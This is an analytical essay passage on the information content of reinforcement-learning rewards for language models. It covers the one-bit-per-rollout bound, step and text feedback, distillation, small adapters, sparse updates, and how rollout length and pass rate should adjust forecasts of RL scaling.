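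Dwarkesh Patel puts more weight on the pass rate. He plots bits per sample against the pass rate on a logarithmic scale, assuming that each tenfold improvement in pass rate takes about the same compute. RL then looks comparable to pretraining only in a narrow range at the high end of the axis. Readers questioned this choice of axis because scaling laws usually describe falling errors, and an axis based on the error rate would make that range much wider.

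They also pointed out that his chart shows RL providing more information than supervised learning at high pass rates. This is impossible, because seeing the correct token always reveals at least as much as learning whether one guess was correct. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, seeing the correct token yields 1.49 bits on average, while sampling a guess and learning whether it is correct yields 0.91.

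### One bit and billions of weights

Each RL update changes billions of weights, which may seem to require far more than one bit per rollout. Schulman's proof shows why it does not. The update from one rollout is

G = S × A

where A is the advantage and S is the direction in weight space that would make the rollout more likely. The trainer can calculate S before anyone has checked the answer, so S contains no information about which answers are correct. Only A depends on the reward. Multiplying a known vector by an unknown number cannot add information beyond what the number carries, so G reveals no more about the reward function than the entropy of A.

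The pass-or-fail rewards for a group of 16 rollouts carry at most 16 bits of information. Before the rewards arrive, the trainer could compute the update for each of the 65,536 (2^16) possible patterns of success and failure, so the rewards only determine which of those updates it applies. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the size of the update but adds no information, because the trainer calculates the deviation from the same rewards.

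The bound applies to policy-gradient methods such as GRPO. Schulman notes that other kinds of RL could learn more from each rollout, for example by training the model to predict what its environment will do. A coding agent reads many error messages and files during a rollout, and these could provide far more than one bit of information. GRPO uses them only as context for the agent's next action.

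### Feedback with more than one bit

Developers can avoid the limit by returning more than pass or fail, most simply by giving partial credit. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

Step-level rewards, also known as process rewards, score each step of a solution. A solution with 50 steps could then yield up to 50 bits, though usually fewer, because some scores are easy to predict from the others. The labels take a lot of work to produce. As *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out, an expert has to evaluate every step, or a formal verifier has to check each inference. Labeling only every few steps takes less work.

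Step-level rewards help most when the model almost never reaches a correct answer. Someone guessing a six-digit code may need a million attempts if they learn only whether the whole code is right, but at most 60 if they learn whether each digit is right. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved a similar result for a simplified language model. When the pretrained model does no better than guessing, the number of outcome rewards it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. With a reward after every token, the number grows only in proportion to the length.

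In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about outcome rewards. They proved that a learner can estimate step rewards from final scores alone, by finding step values that add up to the observed totals. This requires data that already cover the steps a good solution needs, so it does not contradict the result about guessing. The number of rollouts in their guarantee also grows with the cube of the number of steps, so training an agent that takes hundreds of steps could need a lot of rollouts.

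Experimental evidence on whether step-level rewards help is mixed. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained reward models to pick the best of 500 solutions to a mathematics problem, and those trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data. But the paper did not use the reward models for RL. DeepSeek tried step-level rewards while developing R1 and had trouble making them useful.

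Written feedback can carry more information than a pass-or-fail reward, and it takes little extra work to collect because many environments already produce it. A failed program may return an error message that gives the line number and the input that caused the crash. GRPO reduces all of this to a reward of zero. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) instead put the message into the model's context and had the model reassess its attempt, token by token. Training raises the probability of tokens that look better in light of the feedback and lowers it for those that look worse. With an 8-billion-parameter model on competitive programming, this method reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the rollouts.

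*From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, such token scores add up to the logarithm of the factor by which the feedback changes the probability of the whole response. If the feedback makes the response eight times less likely, the scores add up to −3 bits. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model instead revises its answer after reading a critique, then learns to produce the revised answer on the first attempt.

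Hübotter and colleagues also tested their method with pass-or-fail rewards alone. When a rollout failed, they showed the model a successful one from the same group. Their method averaged 70.2% accuracy across science and tool-use tasks, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, and after five hours of training it was ahead in seven of ten comparisons. Both methods received the same one bit per rollout, so the gain came from using those bits better, and GRPO was evidently learning noticeably less than the information limit allows.

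A teacher model can score every token too. In *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model with RL on mathematics, then used it to teach a copy of the model from before that training. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for RL, and distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute. The teacher had already found good strategies through RL, so the copy did not have to search for them. A developer working on its most capable model usually has no better model to use as a teacher.

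That saving is large, but smaller than a count of tokens would suggest, given that rollouts can run to thousands of tokens. One reason is that the scores on different tokens carry overlapping information. Yao, Dou and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, trained a small model on a fixed set of rollouts for one mathematics problem and varied how much of each rollout the teacher scored. Scoring more than the first 1,024 tokens added little, even though the longest setting used seven times as many. Training on a single block of 1,024 tokens shrank the gap between student and teacher by about 92% on that block and by 46–70% on the others, wherever the block was, so much of what one block taught was also available from the others. Pretraining text probably contains a lot of overlap as well, which would be another reason to doubt the full ratio of 13,000.

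### Why RL works despite the count

RL yields very few bits per FLOP, but progress depends on more than that ratio. RL can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand updates, and improvement sometimes shows within ten. Ten updates of the invented run would yield at most 82,000 bits, or about 10 kilobytes.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, who had found the information argument persuasive, proposed an explanation in July 2026 that he called speculative. In his view, the bits from pretraining help the model predict every token, but few of those tokens matter for whether it can, say, fix a bug, so it gets better at fixing bugs only as a by-product. An RL reward carries very little information, but all of it concerns success at the task.

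Millidge describes this as a difference in signal-to-noise ratio. Late in pretraining, each update mixes a little information about any given skill with a lot about everything else. He compares the model to a ball rolling through valleys that contain smaller, deeper valleys. Noise keeps the ball bouncing over the deeper ones. When developers lower the learning rate near the end of pretraining, the noise falls, and the loss drops quickly as the ball settles into them. RL has a similar effect, but the whole improvement is in one kind of task.

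His main evidence is that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts works less well than RL, even though fine-tuning computes a loss on every token. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the only new information in such a dataset is which rollouts succeeded. Fine-tuning on it therefore provides no more bits about the task than RL does. It also leaves out the failures, and that omission, rather than noise, could explain part of the difference.

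An experiment by Thinking Machines supports the idea more directly. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a random sample of its own outputs, which should teach it nothing. Its ability to follow instructions got worse at every practical learning rate. They suggest this happens because each batch differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, so training keeps moving the weights in response to chance differences.

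Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues made much the same argument in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), a few months before Millidge. They calculate that k rollouts with pass-or-fail rewards provide at most k bits per prompt, and they treat everything else in the rollouts as noise. Only features that help with the task go together with high rewards, so over many rollouts the useful signal accumulates and the noise cancels out. A model that learns from a written solution has no reward to separate the method from the author's phrasing, so it has to learn both.

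By the ratio derived above, RL with rollouts of 10,000 tokens provides as much relevant information per FLOP as pretraining if one pretraining bit in 13,000 is relevant to the task. That seems plausible for a narrow skill, though the true share is hard to measure. With rollouts of a million tokens, the share would have to be about one in 1.3 million, so the effect Millidge describes has to be stronger as tasks get longer.

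Millidge accepts that RL still provides few bits of information. It works when a model needs only a small, precise change, so it depends on a strong pretrained model and could not teach a language from scratch. Training beforehand on text similar to the RL tasks raises the pass rate, so each rollout provides more information, and it also leaves less for the model to learn through RL. Older systems learned video games by RL alone, which Millidge thinks is why they needed enormous amounts of play to learn games that a person picks up in minutes.

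His account also implies that RL should improve the skills it rewards and do little for others. Ord reached a similar view from the opposite starting point. His best guess is that RL's low information content limits how broadly a model learns, not how well it learns the tasks it trains on. He expects fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared in each new model when developers were mainly scaling pretraining.

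The bound strictly limits what a model can learn from the rewards themselves. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so if the hypothetical run had to teach unrelated phone numbers through pass-or-fail rewards, it could teach at most about 250,000 of them. But the bound does not measure how useful each bit is. Suppose a model checks its work on one attempt in 64. Picking out that habit takes only 6 bits, and it could raise the model's scores on thousands of problems.

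## Whether low information content should change a forecast

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per rollout. This limit correctly predicts that RL can work by changing a model very little, but it is a much worse guide to how much the model improves. A constant shortage of information lowers the curve of performance against compute without flattening it, and a curve fitted to real RL runs already includes the effect of that shortage. A forecaster should adjust for information mainly when the planned tasks have longer rollouts or lower pass rates than the tasks used to fit the curve.

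### Training a few added weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. It adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix and trains only the thin matrices, whose width is called the rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,192.

Thinking Machines predicted from the one-bit limit that small adapters would be enough for RL, and tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of math problems. Rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, low-rank adapters fell behind on large datasets, apparently because they lacked capacity.

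In one of the RL runs, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so the rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter, the smallest tested, had 3 million parameters, which could hold about 6 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. That is about 19 times the capacity it needed, so the experiment shows that a small adapter is enough but not how much the model learned.

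Thinking Machines calculates that a training pass with LoRA adapters takes slightly more than two-thirds of the usual FLOP, which would lower the 8N rule to about 6N per rollout token.

Morris and colleagues tried much smaller adapters. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds the change to each weight matrix from fixed matrices and trains only the few numbers that set how much of each fixed matrix to add. With 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, RL raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 numbers reached 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%.

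The RL run covered 7,500 problems three times with four attempts each, or about 90,000 rollouts. At up to one bit per rollout, its rewards could carry 90,000 bits, but 13 numbers of this precision can store only 208. A forecaster using these figures would have expected a few hundred rollouts to be enough. The run may not have needed all 90,000, but the gap suggests that the supply of bits did not limit it.

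Some of the gain may reflect answer format more than reasoning. In a second set of tests, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training 13 numbers raised this only to 91.8%. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%. But on a version of the model specialised in mathematics, training 196 numbers gave only 29% of the gain, and even 100,000 gave only 80%. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models. Morris and colleagues, who tested only mathematics, suggest that the model may already have the knowledge it needs and only have to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

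Changing an adapter's size also changes how far each update moves the model, which could distort such comparisons. Morris and colleagues searched for the best learning rate at each size. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) instead fixes the learning rate so that TinyLoRA adapters of every size move the weights at the same speed.

If information determines how large an adapter has to be, rewards with more bits per rollout should need larger adapters. Gernitis tested this in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student report, using 54 short runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Each run used a pass-or-fail reward, a score for each reasoning step, or a teacher's score for each token.

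| Reward | Accuracy with rank-1 adapter | Accuracy with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| Score per step (best point in the run) | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| Teacher's score per token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

Rank 1 was enough in every case. Gernitis concludes that the capacity a model needs depends on how the updates behave during training (the optimisation dynamics), not on information content.

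The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. Each run had 1,600 rollouts, so the pass-or-fail rewards carried at most 1,600 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has between 170,000 and 1.7 million parameters, by the report's rule of thumb. Under the information argument, rank 1 should therefore also be enough for pass-or-fail rewards, and probably for step scores. Only the teacher's scores, on up to 2.5 million tokens, might have used up the adapter's capacity, and those scores overlap heavily. Accuracy was also measured on only 100 test problems.

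The runs are more useful as a warning that extra information does not guarantee faster learning. Pass-or-fail rewards improved the model by about 15 points, while the teacher's scores improved it by about 6. With step scores, the model learned to write more and more steps without ever giving an answer, and its accuracy fell to about zero.

### Counting changed weights

Other studies count how many weights RL changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. RL left 68.5–96% of the weights unchanged (86% in DeepSeek's R1-Zero), while supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15%. These results may not mean that RL provides little information.

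However, the count depends heavily on rounding. Many systems store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has too few digits to record very small updates. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a more careful test for this format and found that RL left 36–92% of weights unchanged. When they raised the learning rate, so that more updates were large enough to register, most of the sparsity disappeared.

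In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how many weights changed in single updates to a 30-billion-parameter model. Over 99% changed in the 32-bit copy that the trainer keeps, but only about 0.6% changed in bfloat16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. The number of changed weights can't measure information if it varies this much with the storage format.

Even the rounded count of changed weights is far larger than the number of bits the rewards could have supplied. If 14% of R1-Zero's 671 billion weights changed, about 94 billion did, while the run's rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes were spread across almost every direction available in each weight matrix, so an update can be sparse without being low-rank.

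*On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) compares three training methods on one 8-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning left 8.1% of the weights unchanged, distillation 51.6% and RL 77.2%. This order only roughly matches the amount of feedback each method gives, since supervised fine-tuning and distillation both give feedback on every token. The supervised run also started from the pretrained model, while the other two started from the supervised model. Confining the updates to 16 directions per matrix made supervised fine-tuning worse but not distillation, so token-level feedback does not always need a large change to the weights.

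Because updates are sparse, Hu and colleagues could send only the changed weights from the trainer to the generator, which reduced the data sent by a factor of 60 to 100. This makes it easier to spread an RL run over several data centres, which could matter more for forecasting RL spending than for forecasting RL's returns.

### What distillation saves

Distillation seems to test directly how much more information helps, because the teacher scores every token. The 50- to 100-fold reduction in compute that Thinking Machines reported came partly from fewer updates and partly from shorter rollouts and smaller batches. Thinking Machines also cites results from the Qwen team, in which RL reached 67.6% on AIME 2024 after 17,920 GPU-hours and distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800.

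However, a teacher gives the student more than extra bits of information, because the student no longer has to search for a strategy. Thinking Machines suggests that this search uses most of RL's compute and the updates use little. In one test, the student trained on a single mathematics problem, with 20 updates of 256 rollouts each, and roughly matched its teacher on AIME. It evidently learned general reasoning habits from the teacher, since the answer to one problem would not have helped it with others.

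This design shows that copying a skill takes little compute, but not that RL would have found the skill sooner with more informative rewards. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) recommends pass-or-fail rewards for models that can explore and discover better behaviour, and a teacher's token scores for transferring that behaviour to a smaller model.

Copying skills from earlier RL runs into a new model also complicates forecasts of RL compute, because the new model's final run may use less RL compute even though the developer's total spending on RL has risen.

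Token scores may also be least reliable on long tasks, where pass-or-fail rewards carry the least information per token. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the usual method of scoring single tokens is brittle on long tasks, and proposes a fix. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, a researcher's blog post, notes that a teacher can penalise tokens that differ from its own only in style. A verifiable reward has less of this bias but gives no guidance on individual tokens.

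### Why a constant inefficiency does not flatten the curve

Suppose that a score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in compute C:

score = a + b × log₁₀ C

If RL needs k times as much compute as pretraining for the same effect, C becomes C/k:

score = a − b × log₁₀ k + b × log₁₀ C

With k = 10,000, the line is 4b points lower, but its slope is still b. Ord accepted this objection to his explanation of RL's shallow slope. The slope changes only if k grows during training. For example, if k grew in proportion to the square root of C, the slope would be b/2.

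The reader who raised the objection under Ord's essay listed three ways RL could become less efficient as training goes on. Pass rates can rise towards 100%, which makes each reward more predictable. Rollouts can get longer, so each bit takes more compute. The model can also overfit its training tasks, so the rewards carry less information relevant to the benchmark.

The reader thought only the second clearly makes RL's slope shallower than pretraining's. Pretraining may also yield less information as the model improves, and better tasks can reduce overfitting. The reader expected RL's slope to approach pretraining's over time. Adding compute was cheaper than adding good tasks while RL runs were small, but as compute becomes the larger expense, developers have more reason to improve tasks too.

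### Illustration: rollouts that lengthen during training

Ord's reply was that rollouts lengthened during DeepSeek's R1-Zero run. The calculation below is an illustration of that argument, not a fit to DeepSeek's scores. It makes four assumptions:

- Rollout length grows in proportion to n, the number of rollouts so far.
- Compute per token stays the same.
- Every rollout carries the same number of bits.
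- The score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of total bits.

Total tokens, and therefore compute, grow as n². Total bits grow as n, which is the square root of compute. The score is then

score = a + b × log₁₀ √C = a + (b/2) × log₁₀ C

More generally, if length grows as n to the power m, the slope is b ÷ (m + 1).

The slope is exactly half only if rollouts start near zero length. R1-Zero's rollouts started at about 500 tokens and grew by roughly one token per step, so under the other assumptions the penalty would have built up gradually.

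| Training step | Tokens per rollout | Slope compared with constant length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1,600 | 66% |
| 8,000 | 9,000 | 53% |
| 80,000 (extrapolated) | 86,000 | 50% |

Between steps 100 and 8,000, the number of rollouts grows 80-fold and compute grows about 690-fold. The average slope over that range is two-thirds of what it would be if rollout length stayed constant.

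Each assumption can fail. If developers held rollout length constant, the slope would return to b, but they have little reason to do so when good tasks are scarcer than compute. The assumption about compute fails in the other direction, because attention uses more compute per token in very long rollouts.

Intermediate rewards could also restore the slope to b. This would happen if the number of independent rewards grew in proportion to rollout length, because bits would then grow as n², as compute does. If many of the rewards overlapped, so that information per rollout grew only with the square root of length, the slope would be three-quarters of b.

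The assumption of constant bits per rollout depends on the pass rate. If a curriculum keeps replacing easy tasks so that the model succeeds about half the time, each rollout stays near the maximum of one bit. This prevents the slope from falling further as the model improves, but it does not remove the effect of length, and harder tasks may need longer rollouts. On tasks that start out very hard, a rising pass rate can increase the bits per rollout. A rise from 1% to 50% gives 12 times as many, enough to offset a 12-fold increase in length.

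The assumption that links bits to scores is the weakest. The TinyLoRA results suggest that a useful change to the model can need far fewer bits than the rewards supply, so the score may not depend on total bits in any simple way.

Even if all four assumptions hold, the illustration explains only part of Ord's estimate that RL needs three times as many factors of ten in compute as pretraining. Lengthening rollouts could account for a factor of two, which leaves a factor of 1.5 unexplained.

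### Three forecasting rules

A forecaster could ignore information content and extend the measured curve, or apply a fixed discount to every FLOP of RL. A third option is to start from the measured curve and use RL's bits per FLOP, h(p) ÷ 8NT, to adjust it only when the rollout length T or the pass rate p changes.

Suppose a curve comes from tasks with 10,000-token rollouts and a 50% pass rate, and the developer plans to train on agent tasks with 100,000-token rollouts. The table compares the rules' predictions.

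| Rule | RL compute for the same gain, pass rate still 50% | Same, pass rate 10% | Slope if length keeps growing with the number of rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore information | No change | No change | No change |
| Fixed discount | No change | No change | No change |
| Adjust for length and pass rate | 10 times as much | 21 times as much | About half |

The first two rules make the same predictions once a forecaster has RL results to fit, because a constant factor only changes the height of the fitted line. They differ when the forecaster has no RL results and converts RL compute into an equivalent amount of pretraining compute. The information count for the hypothetical run with 10,000-token rollouts gave a ratio of about 13,000. Dividing by that ratio, 1e26 FLOP of RL would be equivalent to about 8e21 FLOP of pretraining. For a model pretrained with 1e26 FLOP, that is an increase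 of less than 0.01%, which is too small to notice.

Results from reasoning models clearly contradict this. A forecaster could choose a smaller discount to match those results, but the discount would then be based on the results rather than the bit count. The fixed discount is therefore the least useful of the three rules.

### Avoiding double counting

The horizontal axis of a fitted curve mostly determines whether the curve already includes the effect of longer rollouts. OpenAI's o1 and o3 chart shows accuracy against training compute, and Khatri and colleagues plot pass rates against GPU-hours. If rollouts got longer during those runs, the extra compute is already in the curve. A forecaster who takes a gain of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute from OpenAI's chart, then halves it to account for longer rollouts, counts the same effect twice. Over a hundredfold increase, this would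 cut the predicted gain from 30 points to 15.

Curves plotted against RL steps, such as those from Meta and Microsoft AI, do not include the extra compute that longer rollouts use. Neither do the curves from Cheng, Xie and colleagues, who measure compute by the number of rollouts. A forecaster has to estimate how long future rollouts will be before converting these curves to FLOP. All of these curves already reflect any change in pass rate during the run.

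A compute axis covers only the rollout lengths that occurred in the run. If its rollouts reached 14,000 tokens and the next run will use 100,000, the adjustment under the third rule should cover only the difference between those two lengths, not the whole gap between RL and pretraining.

### The case for each side

One argument for leaving information content out of a forecast is that it predicts results badly. By the bit count, RL might account for a millionth of the information in o3's weights, yet o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o. TinyLoRA improved a model by training only 208 bits of parameters. Millidge's idea that nearly all of the few bits learned in RL concern the task could explain these results. Schulman did use the one-bit limit to make a successful prediction, but it was about the size of adapters, not how far RL could improve models.

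The other side's best argument is that search takes more compute when attempts are long and successes are rare, even if the final change to the model is tiny. Ord expects most future gains from RL to depend on models using many more reasoning tokens. Training would then need longer rollouts too, so the same compute would allow fewer attempts.

The number of bits may also limit how broadly skills transfer. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked Millidge, Schulman and Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten what technical reason could prevent superintelligence by 2036. Millidge described models that become extremely good at everything that has a benchmark or training environment but still fall short in the real world. He thought this unlikely, because RL already produces some generalisation in practice. Schulman agreed with the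 scenario and added that weak judgement, or an inability to check their own work, could continue to limit models. O'Neill answered that the current recipe might be far from the best possible learner.

These views allow for rapid progress on tasks that developers can train on and slower progress elsewhere. For the trained tasks, the third rule seems the best starting point when rollouts get much longer, though the tenfold adjustment in the example is rough. Useful feedback during a task would reduce the adjustment, and the difficulty of working out which of many steps caused a failure could increase it. For a forecast that stays close to the tasks and lengths already measured, extending the curve is simpler and probably just as good.

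### Observations that would separate the rules

The experiments so far weakly support the third rule, but none tests it cleanly. In the digit-recognition experiment by Hilton and colleagues, the training needed rose roughly in proportion to the horizon once the horizon was long. Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on rollout length 2.3-fold, and the model took 4.5 times as many GPU-hours to reach 90% of its gain. The performance ceiling also rose, so length may not explain the whole increase in GPU-hours.

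*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, tested the effect of pass rate by training small networks to memorise one number out of N. Supervised learning took two episodes regardless of N. RL with a pass-or-fail reward took 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500. The entropy formula at the initial pass rate of 1/N predicts about 7, 82 and 431 episodes, which roughly matches the growth. But information should matter most on tasks like memorising an arbitrary number, and the post's attempt to repeat the test with language models failed.

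A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model on short and long tasks with the same pass rate. If rollouts on the long tasks were ten times as long, those tasks would need about ten times as much compute for the same gain under the third rule, but no more compute under the first two. A second version could add feedback partway through the long tasks, and if the added information made up for the extra length, that would also favour the third rule.

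Developers could test whether information predicts scores better than compute does by plotting scores from their existing logs against the total entropy of the rewards and against FLOP. Information would be the better predictor if runs with different rollout lengths fell on one curve against entropy but on separate curves against FLOP. Outsiders could run the same test if developers published average rollout lengths and pass rates along with their training curves.
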